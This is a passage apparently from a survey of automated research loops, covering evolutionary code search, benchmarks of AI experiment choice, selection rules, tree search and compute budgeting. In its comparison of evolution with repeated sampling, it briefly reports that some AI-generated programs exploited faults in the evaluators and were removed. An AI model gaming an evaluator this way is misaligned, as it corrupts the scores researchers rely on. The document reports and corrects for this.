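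Something similar seems to have happened on the pre-training task. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas made one of two simple changes, either swapping one normalization layer for another or averaging the weights from recent checkpoints. By round 68, 119 of the 128 did. The model's reasoning before each idea also became shorter. In the early rounds, ideas with longer reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

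The average reward on this task rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but fewer failures could explain the whole increase. An idea that only matched the starting script's loss of 3.255 would get a reward of about 0.307. If every idea that ran successfully got that reward, the two averages would correspond to 63% and 80% of ideas running successfully.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task: adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding longer outputs, and penalizing ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. The length reward stopped the reasoning from shrinking, and the penalty kept the ideas varied, but neither gave clearly better scores. The researchers stopped these runs early, so the remedies may still work with more training or a different design. The search used stronger models, so the result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is worse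 than search in general.

### Does a hypothesis help?

Smith designed *The Little Scientist* as a loop that follows the scientific method. For each candidate, the model states a hypothesis, predicts the score, writes and tests the code, and compares the result with the prediction. If the model gets stuck, a second agent suggests a new way to look at the problem, drawing on an unrelated field such as architecture.

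The resulting motif finder, DALE, beat the established tool STREME on data for 132 proteins. DALE's average AUROC, the probability that a program ranks a real binding sequence above a fake one, was 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME. DALE also ran eleven times as fast.

Smith argues that hypothesis-driven search is more efficient than evolutionary search when evaluation takes little compute, and notes that DALE took about 2,100 model calls, whereas FunSearch needed two million programs for one mathematical result. This comparison isn't fair, because FunSearch used a much older and weaker model. The problems may also differ greatly in difficulty, since FunSearch was looking for a mathematical object and DALE is a tool for analysing DNA.

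Each FunSearch sample was one short function, whereas each of Smith's calls started an agent that could read files, search the web and test its code repeatedly. Smith's calls used 106,000 tokens on average, or 229 million in total. If a FunSearch sample took 500 to 1,000 tokens including its prompt, which is a guess, two million samples would take 1 to 2 billion tokens. FunSearch would then have used about four to nine times as many tokens as Smith, though it made almost a thousand times as many calls. The difference in cost is smaller still. Smith estimates a few hundred dollars for DALE and gives $800 to $1,400 for the FunSearch result. Neither estimate includes the work of redesigning the loop, which Smith did after the first 1,588 calls had stalled.

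Smith's later experiments are better evidence, and they contradict the original idea. Smith tested ten versions of the loop, most of them with some part removed, usually in ten runs each. For comparison, Smith drew independent samples from the same language model and estimated the best score to expect from 15 of them. After 15 scored attempts, the averages were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 |
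| Best of 15 independent samples | 0.846 |
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |

The minimal prompt contained only the problem, the evaluator's interface, the starting program and the latest attempt. The full method used seven to eight times as many tokens as the independent samples and did worse. Across the five versions that made predictions, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and the predictions didn't improve during a run.

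Smith concludes that automated research amounts to sampling, selecting and remixing what a model already learned in training. This goes further than the evidence, which covers one task and one model, GLM-4.7. The minimal version is itself a loop, and it clearly beat independent sampling on the score it was optimizing, as the search by Si and colleagues did. On a separate test with real genomic data, the minimal loop's advantage disappeared. Its best program scored 0.874, and the best independent sample scored 0.876. So the experiments support showing the model its last attempt, but not making it write up each experiment as a scientist would.

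### Measuring how well models choose experiments

A loop's score depends on both the choice of experiments and the quality of the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure the choice alone. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each run has 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor and at most 120 hours in total.

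They recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same coding agent under the same limits but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed,

where both times are for reaching the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and a model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2.

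The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

The final scores improved much more slowly. Opus 5.5 improved on a deliberately weak starting solution by only 14% more than the experts did, and this measure has doubled about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because many hours of computing late in a run may produce only a small improvement, so a model that finishes slightly higher may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

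The tasks also suit automation better than most research does, because a quick and reliable score is always available. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were only four tasks, and the experts hadn't faced the harder version.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

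More thinking between experiments may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during experiments, it needed about 28% less compute to reach the same scores, although this difference was also within the margin of error. In these runs, the model often made numerical predictions, like Smith's, but it also searched the literature much more widely, so any benefit may not have come from the predictions.

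*TasteVal* gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%.

### A less favourable result from ResearchGym

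Eight months before *TasteVal*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) reported much weaker performance in *ResearchGym*. They took five papers that leading conferences had highlighted in 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked an agent to beat the remaining baselines. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs.

That run, the only success, beat the baseline by 11.5% on a task about explaining predictions from time series. The figure averages a 31% gain on one measure and an 8% loss on another.

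The two benchmarks differ in more than their dates:

| | ResearchGym | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | the agent being tested | a fixed coding agent |
| Main budget per run | 12 hours and $10 of model use | 40 hours of GPU time, with no limit on tokens |
| What counts as success | beating a strong published method | matching an expert's score with less computing |
| Strongest models tested | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |

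GPT-5 appears in both papers, which helps separate these explanations. In *TasteVal* it had a multiplier of 0.12, so it needed about eight times as much compute as the experts. GPT-5 was therefore a poor judge of experiments even when a capable agent wrote its code. Much of the difference between the headline results comes from the newer models.

Coding was also a serious problem. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a hint, a short description of each paper's missing method, and it still didn't beat the baselines. In a reinforcement learning task, the agent described the method correctly, but its generator never produced any data. The average return was 71, compared with about 4,100 in the paper. They conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do. But the hints may have helped somewhat. Average performance relative to the original papers was 53% with hints and 39% without,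 though each task had only one run with a hint.

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but this didn't help, and the agent mostly used the extra budget for retries. The newer models in *TasteVal* made better use of long runs. After the thirtieth hour of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### Familiar ideas and lost diversity

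A proposer that always suggests the same kind of change can stall a loop even if every candidate runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs of a task that involved training a network on new categories without losing the old ones. In every run, the agents combined a small set of extra trainable weights with a penalty for changing the important existing ones. The agents' names for their methods, such as ELoRA and CoSiLoRA, made them look more different than they were. The task description left the approach open, but the agents usually settled early on one idea, often influenced by the baseline code.

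Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 final submissions with the existing literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known components. Some changed the structure of a component, but none introduced a new component. The experts' submissions were similar, with 20% tuning a recipe, 72% combining known components, 8% modifying a component and none inventing one. The lack of invention may therefore be due more to the short, well-defined tasks than to the language models. Combining known components also worked better than tuning alone. In runs with a multiplier above 0.5, combinations were the most common type of submission.

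Part of the repetition comes from the models themselves. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found this in *Mutation Without Variation* by removing selection. They asked a language model to change a small robot-control program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program. They counted two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as whether the robot turned left or right. A typical chain contained about 10 different structures, while random mutation produced about 143 from the same starting programs.

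The wording of the prompt made a large difference. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, and "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. The second figure overstates the problem, because that prompt asked for small changes. But Gurkan and colleagues also found that prompts with similar meanings could give very different results. The choice of model mattered too, and versions with reasoning turned on produced more variety. The experiment used a tiny programming language and mostly small models, and it didn't measure whether the programs were any good. Quality matters because random mutation also produces plenty of variety, but most of it is useless in ordinary code.

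Designers have tried several remedies besides changing the prompt. AlphaEvolve mixes a fast model with a stronger one, and many loops choose parent programs partly for variety. Giving agents access to the literature wasn't enough in *ResearchGym*, where they rarely searched it for inspiration even though the prompt strongly encouraged them to.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a loop that checks whether a candidate program is new before running it. The loop converts the program's editable code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of archived programs. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If not, the loop rejects it, which avoids running near-duplicates. The loop also prompts language models to rewrite programs completely and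 to combine two archived programs.

This filter catches similar code, but it can miss a repeated idea when two programs implement it so differently that their similarity is too low to trigger the second check. The methods that kept reappearing in *ResearchGym* under new names might well have passed the filter.

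## How a loop remembers results and chooses what to build on

Greedy selection, the rule in Karpathy's autoresearch, keeps a change only if it improves the score. It can miss an improvement that needs two changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training script has these scores in bits per byte (lower is better):

| | Old learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimizer | 1.000 | 1.012 |
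| New optimizer | 1.008 | 0.980 |

The new optimizer works well only with the higher learning rate, so each change by itself makes the script worse. A greedy loop that starts from 1.000 rejects both and never reaches 0.980, unless the proposer happens to make both changes in one edit.

A greedy loop can also stall even when a single change would improve the result. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) ran one three times on Karpathy's task, with 30 five-minute rounds per run and a DeepSeek model proposing the changes. The runs went almost the same way. The model tried a larger batch size, which failed, and then found two small improvements. It spent the remaining 27 rounds proposing those two changes again, with up to 22 rejections in a row. Reducing the batch size would have helped at least five times as much as either change, but the model never tried it. It repeated itself because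 it was given nearly the same script each round.

### Giving weaker candidates a chance

Many loops keep a population of candidates and pick the parent at random, with better candidates more likely. If candidate i has score sᵢ, where higher is better, a common formula for its probability is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. In the example above, suppose the score is negative bits per byte and the archive holds the starting script and the two failed changes. With T = 0.01, the starting script has a 57% chance of selection, the new optimizer 26% and the higher learning rate 17%. The loop builds on one of the failed changes in almost half of the rounds, and from either one a single edit leads to 0.980 bits per byte. With T = 0.001, the starting script's chance is 99.97%, so the rule is practically greedy. With T = 1, all three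 are about equally likely.

FunSearch uses a version of this formula, but random selection doesn't prevent the descendants of one early success from taking over the population. It therefore splits its archive into islands, separate populations whose programs never appear together in a prompt. At regular intervals it empties the half of the islands whose best programs are weakest, and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. Between resets, the islands can develop different approaches. The resets move effort away from poor approaches, although they can delete a good one that was slow to develop.

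MAP-Elites, which AlphaEvolve combines with islands, protects variety more directly by keeping the best candidate of each kind. The user chooses features, such as a program's length and running time, and divides each into ranges. Ten ranges for each of two features make a grid of 100 cells, and each cell holds one program. A new program competes only with the program in its own cell, so a long, fast program that scores 0.70 can survive alongside a short, slow one that scores 0.80. The grid is useful only if the features are relevant to solving the problem, because otherwise it preserves irrelevant differences.

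### Tree search

A loop can also store its archive as a tree that links each program to the one it came from. When a branch stops improving, the search can go back to an earlier program and start another branch. The selection rule has to divide attempts between branches that have done well and branches the search has hardly tried.

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes scientific software, works this way. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, described it in a preprint, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, announced its publication in *Nature* in May 2026. The code repository, Google Research's *ERA*, names the method Flat UCB Tree Search, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. In each round it picks the program with the highest value of

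rank score + c · P · √N ÷ (1 + n)

The rank score depends on how the program compares with the others in the tree. N is the total number of visits so far, n is the number of visits to this program, P is a weight given to the program in advance, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for programs that the search has rarely visited. An invented example with rank scores from 0 to 1, c · P = 0.5 and N = 16 shows the effect:

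| Program | Rank score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The search picks B, even though A has the best score. Each visit to B shrinks its bonus, so the search soon returns to A unless B leads to something better. Because the search uses ranks instead of raw scores, the same constant can work for tasks with very different score scales.

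Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It did substantially better than the best of 1,000 calls to the language model, and also beat AIDE, an earlier tree-search agent. They credit ERA's ability to back out of a line of edits that has stopped improving. But the tree search also shows the model a previous attempt, which may explain part of the advantage over separate calls. The error bars show the variation between contests, not between repeated runs.

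One of ERA's scientific tasks was to remove differences between laboratories from gene-activity data on single cells. The search used one dataset, and the final test used six others with about 1.7 million cells. The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. Part of its gain came from combining two existing methods, ComBat and BBKNN, which ERA first did in attempt 429. The researchers then prompted ERA with all 55 pairings of 11 methods, and 24 of the resulting programs beat both methods they combined. ERA's success therefore depends on the ideas in the prompt as well as on the tree search.

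Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, describe a tree search that also considers how long a candidate takes to run. Its reward is

R = G · (t/L)^(−0.07)

where G is the candidate's score scaled to between 0 and 1, t is its running time and L is the time limit. If two programs score equally well but one runs for one hour and the other for four, the faster one gets a reward about 10% higher. With this adjustment, 19.5% of the valid solutions improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% without it. Each figure has a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, so the benefit is plausible but not certain.

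### Remembering why a change worked

An archived score doesn't show why a program did well, so MARS has a language model compare the code of each valid solution with the best earlier solution and write a short lesson about what made the difference. Later prompts include the 30 most recent lessons. About 66% of solutions used at least one lesson, and 63% of the lessons they used came from a different branch of the tree, so the lessons carry information between branches that would otherwise develop separately. A language model checked 3,611 lessons and judged that 88% identified the cause correctly.

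On 75 Kaggle contests with three runs each, MARS won medals in 56.0% of attempts, compared with 37.8% for the tree-search agent AIRA-dojo using the same model, Gemini 3 Pro. Removing MARS's memory greatly reduced its performance on the 22 easiest contests. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS cost $60.5 per contest and AIRA-dojo $39.0, so comparing them at equal running time favoured MARS. However, a four-hour version of MARS cost $9.6 and had a higher medal rate (28.4%) than AIRA-dojo did in 24 hours (24.4%).

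A loop that archives only programs can repeat a lot of work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that about 30% of the lines added during evolutionary searches were identical to lines the same search had deleted earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. Showing the model what earlier edits removed from a program might help, since the program's current code and score don't contain that information.

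### Searches that change their own rules

The best selection rule may differ between tasks or between stages of a search, so some loops adjust it as they run. ShinkaEvolve adjusts which language model writes the next edit. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which the best of several options has to be found by trying them. It uses models more often if their edits have helped, but still tries the others occasionally in case they would do better.

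Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, go further by having a language model rewrite the selection rule itself. EvoX starts with a rule that picks parents at random. After every window of ten rounds in a 100-round search, it checks how much the best score has risen. If the gain is below a threshold, a language model writes a new rule, using a summary of the archive and a record of how earlier rules performed. The record scores each rule as

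J = (s_end − s_start) · log(1 + s_start) ÷ √W

where s_start and s_end are the best scores before and after the window, and W is its length. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a higher starting score, which are usually harder to make.

In one example, EvoX evolved a program that filters noise from a signal without adding too much delay. Random selection raised the score from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stalled, and a greedy rule didn't help. The next rule paired programs with different strengths, such as a smooth filter and a fast one, and raised the score by 0.119. A later rule added a bonus for neglected programs and a request for larger changes, which raised the score by another 0.056. The final score was 34% higher than the score from random selection alone.

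EvoX scored higher than the other open systems in the comparison on most of the nearly 200 tasks, with three runs per method on the mathematical and systems tasks. But the main results leave out the random rule that EvoX starts from, and the full results in the appendix, which include it, are less impressive. On the task of planning data transfers between cloud regions, random selection with GPT-5 had an average cost of 659, slightly better than EvoX's 662. Random selection also had a better average than OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on five of the six systems tasks, and a better average than ShinkaEvolve on four. EvoX still had a clear advantage on some tasks, including the noise filter, but its average there with GPT-5 is uncertain because the main results give 0.711 and the appendix gives 0.658.

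Three runs may also be too few to rank such methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve 40 times each on five tasks. On the data-transfer task, EvoX had the worst expected score from a single run but the best when a user could keep the best of 40 runs. The best way to divide a fixed number of proposals among runs also differed between systems. With about 800 proposals on a scheduling task called PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds.

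Qu and Lu tried a similar idea in *Bilevel Autoresearch*. Their inner loop is the greedy one that got stuck on Karpathy's task. An outer loop, using the same DeepSeek model, reads the inner loop's code and results and writes new search code for it. A simpler outer loop only adjusts the search settings, for example by freezing a parameter that has stopped helping. Four versions with three runs each changed bits per byte as follows:

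| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
| With adjusted settings | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 |
| With adjusted settings and new search code | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 |
| With new search code only | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 |

All four large gains came from reducing the batch size. In the third version, the new code listed recently tried settings that the proposer couldn't repeat, which could plausibly have pushed it toward smaller batches. By contrast, adjusting the settings alone froze the batch size after the failed increase, so the model couldn't try a decrease.

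Qu and Lu describe the third version as a fivefold improvement over the greedy loop. This is hard to accept as evidence for the new code, because the code was never successfully applied in the runs in the last row. If it had no effect, those runs count as runs of the unmodified greedy loop, which then found the smaller batch in two runs out of six, compared with two out of three for the loop with new search code. With so few runs, that difference could easily be luck.

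### Does a broader search do better?

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with different search patterns on eight machine-learning research problems, such as learning from few examples and protecting private training data. The AI Scientist tries many ideas in parallel, AIDE searches a tree, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was told to refine one line of work. Each agent had three attempts at each problem, with 100 steps per attempt. The AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on four of the eight problems.

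Zou and colleagues also measured diversity as the average distance of the code versions' embeddings from their centre. Agents with more diverse code tended to do better on five problems. However, they counted correlations with p-values up to 0.15, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

The comparison is weak evidence about breadth because the agents did very different amounts of work. The AI Scientist completed all its steps, AIDE completed 54% to 69%, and Claude Code stopped after about 7%. Each agent's result was its best test score from any step of any attempt, so the AI Scientist had up to 300 chances on each problem and Claude Code had about 21. Claude Code also used a different language model. AIDE with GPT-5 had the most diverse code but came first on only one problem.

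### Comparisons with repeated sampling

The basic alternative to these methods is to ask a language model for many separate solutions and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this and a slightly more elaborate method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. Neither method uses scores to choose what goes into the prompt.

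On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the method that shows the model earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so individual results may be due to luck. On ten programming contests with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten Kaggle contests with 24 hours each, the method that shows earlier programs beat AIDE on six, but separate sampling matched or beat it on only two. Showing the model earlier programs seems to matter more than choosing them carefully.

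Reformulating the problem improved the result more than changing the search method did. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods reached that value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

The same number of proposals can require different numbers of tokens, because evolutionary prompts include earlier programs and are therefore longer. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference over 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary methods and five tasks. An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while a separate sample used 4,000 to 6,000. The tokens needed for 1,000 evolutionary proposals would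 be enough for nearly 6,000 separate samples.

The table shows the best evolutionary score divided by the best score from separate sampling, after Oved and colleagues removed programs that had exploited faults in the evaluators. The ranges cover the three evolutionary methods.

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
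| Data transfer | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM scheduling | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. It was large only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues emphasize the cost of tokens, but counting tokens reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%. On most of these tasks, evolution had little advantage even with equal numbers of proposals.

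These figures probably understate how well evolution does in a long search. Oved and colleagues had a limited pool of separate samples, so their comparison covers only about the first fifth of the evolutionary proposals. By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. A 1% lead can also matter in mathematics, where it may be the difference between matching a known result and setting a new record.

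*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result with programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Over ten runs per method, with 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving while separate prompting gained little after the first few attempts. The paper compared the methods by number of proposals, not tokens.

### When a more elaborate search is worth it

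An archive and a selection rule are most useful when good solutions take many steps to build. Oved and colleagues suggest that this is why evolution did well on the Heilbronn problem, where edits to a good program kept producing better ones. If the model often writes a near-best program in one attempt, asking it again takes less compute than running an evolutionary search. A small batch of separate samples can help distinguish these cases, because it shows how quickly the best score levels off. It also provides a baseline for the more elaborate method.

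The compute needed to run each candidate also matters. Six times as many samples means six times as many evaluations, which is fine if each takes a second. But if each is a five-hour training job, the evaluations use far more compute than generating the tokens, and a method that needs fewer candidates is worth its longer prompts. For experiments that need a lot of compute, it is fairer to compare methods at equal numbers of proposals than at equal numbers of tokens.

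Even then, evolution may not be the best method for the whole search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* found that on mathematical tasks, ordinary statistical tuning of the numbers in one intermediate program often matched or beat evolution's final result. A loop could use the language model to find a good structure, then tune the numbers with a method such as TPE, which also did well on Karpathy's script.

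## The cost and speed of running experiments

A candidate provides no feedback to the loop until the executor has run it. This can take from a second for some programs to weeks for some training runs, so running time often limits a search more than the language model does.

### What the executor does

The executor has to run code that a language model has just written and nobody has read. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research agent from Meta handles this. Each worker has its own GPU and runs code in a container, a sealed-off software environment that the executor deletes afterwards. The agent can install whatever it needs inside the container. If a program crashes, the other workers keep running. A separate container with the same hardware scores the finished candidate.

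Some executors also block the internet. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a set of medical tasks for research agents, does this and gives each attempt 12 hours.

Candidates wait in a queue until a worker is free. In the commercial version of AlphaEvolve, if the queue is empty, the worker waits, for example for 15 seconds, and tries again. Google Cloud advises users to set a time limit of at most 30 minutes per run. If a run reaches the limit, they should stop it and submit a very low score, such as −100,000, with a note about what went wrong. Submitting the score releases the candidate's lock. Google Cloud also advises users to scan each candidate before running it and reject code that calls certain functions, such as `eval`, which can run any text as code.

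A time limit per candidate makes the computing time of a search predictable. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that when AlphaEvolve was applied to mathematics, each candidate had a fixed time, so total computing time was proportional to the number of calls to the language model. But a short limit rules out good candidates that need longer. AIRA2 allows up to nine hours per run.

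Even an agent that runs experiments reliably can waste compute. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes agents that rediscover known bugs, stop before using their full budget, or continue with a failing approach until the budget runs out.

Workers can also sit idle because runs differ in length. Suppose four workers start together, and three runs take one hour while the other takes four. If the loop waits for all four runs to finish before starting the next batch, three workers are idle for three hours each, wasting 9 of 16 worker-hours. An asynchronous executor gives each worker a new candidate as soon as its previous run ends. With this design, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system ran about eight times as many experiments on eight GPUs as on one.

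*FlashEvolve* (2026) overlaps language-model requests from different stages and rounds. In the same time, it produced 3.5 times as many proposals as GEPA, a loop that evolves prompts.

The drawback of running experiments asynchronously is that the proposer has to write each new candidate without the results of runs still in progress. With eight workers, there are usually seven such runs.

### Breadth and depth

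If W workers run in parallel, each run takes time t and the deadline is T, then a loop gets

experiments = W · T/t
successive rounds = T/t

The number of workers appears only in the first formula. For one week and 16 workers, the formulas give:

| Time per run | Experiments | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 32,256 | 2,016 |
| 3 hours | 896 | 56 |
| 1 month | 0 | 0 |

More machines let a loop test more candidates at once, but they don't speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. If a training run takes a month on the hardware assigned to it, adding machines for other experiments won't make it finish sooner.

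Evaluation time adds up when a good solution takes many successive steps. AlphaEvolve's program for multiplying 4×4 matrices came from a chain of 15 mutations. If each had taken three hours to evaluate, that chain alone would have taken 45 hours. At 100 hours each, it would have taken about two months.

Extra machines can help with depth if they split a single run between them. Novikov and colleagues note that this is easy when the evaluator tests a search program from many random starting points. 100 compute-hours of testing could then take 100 machines about an hour. Training is harder to split because each weight update starts from the result of the previous one. In the protocol in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), each candidate tries each of 60 problems ten times. Up to 400 of these 600 attempts may run at once, but the protocol's 50 rounds must run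 one after another.

Real loops complete fewer rounds than the formula suggests because the proposer also takes time. With about a minute of setup and thinking per experiment, Karpathy's five-minute runs allow 1,680 rounds a week rather than 2,016. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), the agent that planned and wrote the changes took 25.6 of the loop's 62.2 hours, so instant evaluations would have made the loop only 2.4 times as fast.

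The same limit applies to extra GPUs. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that two GPUs made each experiment on a small language model only 1.52 times as fast on average, and four only 2.18 times as fast, because the agents' reasoning took as long as before. These figures fit a loop in which extra GPUs can't shorten about 30% of the original time. Such a loop could become at most about 3.3 times as fast, however many GPUs were added.

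Shared machines can be slower still. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) submitted its jobs through a shared cluster's scheduler and ran about 150 in ten weeks.

### What more breadth can achieve

The team behind SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on cloud machines, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for eight hours to improve Karpathy's training script. Claude Code submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. That is roughly 90 an hour, compared with ten on a single GPU.

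The agent also tested 10 to 13 variants at once, often in grids that combined several values of two settings. A grid can find two changes that work only together, which a greedy loop misses. In one five-minute batch, the agent compared six network widths and found that a much wider network did better. But the first 200 experiments, on ordinary settings such as the batch size, had already produced 0.022 of the total gain of 0.029 bits per byte.

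SkyPilot's team reports that its parallel search was nine times as fast as a search on one GPU, taking 8 hours instead of 72. But the team only simulated the slower search. Running the same 700 experiments one at a time would take about 70 hours, so the comparison seems to measure little more than throughput. An agent with one GPU would have seen every result before choosing its next experiment, so it might have needed fewer than 700.

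Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the slower version for real. They tested AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle contests, with three runs each, and measured the average percentage of human entrants that it would have beaten:

| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, no shared archive | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

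Extra GPUs helped much more when workers could build on each other's results through a shared archive. Without one, every attempt started from scratch, and eight GPUs did about as well as a single GPU with an archive. Even with an archive, going from four GPUs to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours.

Running more GPUs in parallel can partly replace running for longer, however. With 24 GPU-hours of compute, eight GPUs running for 3 hours scored 59.9, and one GPU running for 24 hours scored 56.8. That difference is within the margin of error, but the lead grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a varied population keeps the search from getting stuck.

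They also fitted a formula to these results. For a budget of C GPU-hours, it puts the best number of workers at

N = √(γC/β),

where γ describes how quickly one worker improves with time and β describes how much additional workers help. With their values for Gemini 3.0 Pro, a budget of 24 GPU-hours is best spent on four workers for six hours, and 96 GPU-hours on seven workers for about 14 hours. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the formula recommends only two workers for the smaller budget.

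The best balance between depth and breadth seems to vary a lot. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) compared different mixes with five models on three tasks and found that how depth and breadth interact depends on the task. They propose treating parallel searches as a bandit problem, giving more model calls to the searches that are doing well. Oved and colleagues found that the best number of rounds was often well below common practice, and that the budget for the extra rounds would have been better used on additional runs.

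### Evaluation cascades

An evaluation cascade saves the full test, which can take 100 compute-hours in AlphaEvolve, for the most promising candidates. Suppose a quick check takes 0.1 compute-hours and 20% of candidates pass. A short run then takes 1 compute-hour, and 10% of the remaining candidates pass. Only these get the full test of 100 compute-hours. The average candidate uses

0.1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.3 compute-hours.

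With 100,000 compute-hours, a loop could give the full test to 1,000 candidates or put about 43,000 through the cascade. Only 2% of candidates in the cascade reach the full test, but it still accounts for 2.0 of the average 2.3 compute-hours per candidate. Making the short run stricter therefore saves more compute than speeding up the quick check. If only 5% of the candidates that entered the short run passed it, the average would fall to 1.3 compute-hours, while cutting the quick check's time to zero would save only 0.1.

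The early tests also reject some good candidates. If the quick check wrongly rejects 30% of them and the short run wrongly rejects 20% of those that remain, the share that reaches the full test is

0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

This can still be worthwhile. The loop tries 43 times as many candidates with the same compute, so about 24 times as many good ones reach the full test, provided the proposer can write the extra candidates without a drop in quality.

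The calculation also assumes that errors in the early tests are random. But a short training run favours changes that help quickly, so it may reject nearly every change that helps only late in training, however many of them the proposer writes. How much this matters depends on how well small runs predict large ones.

A cascade doesn't shorten the wait for a good candidate's final score either, because that candidate goes through every test. The loop can build on the candidate sooner only by using its results from the early tests.

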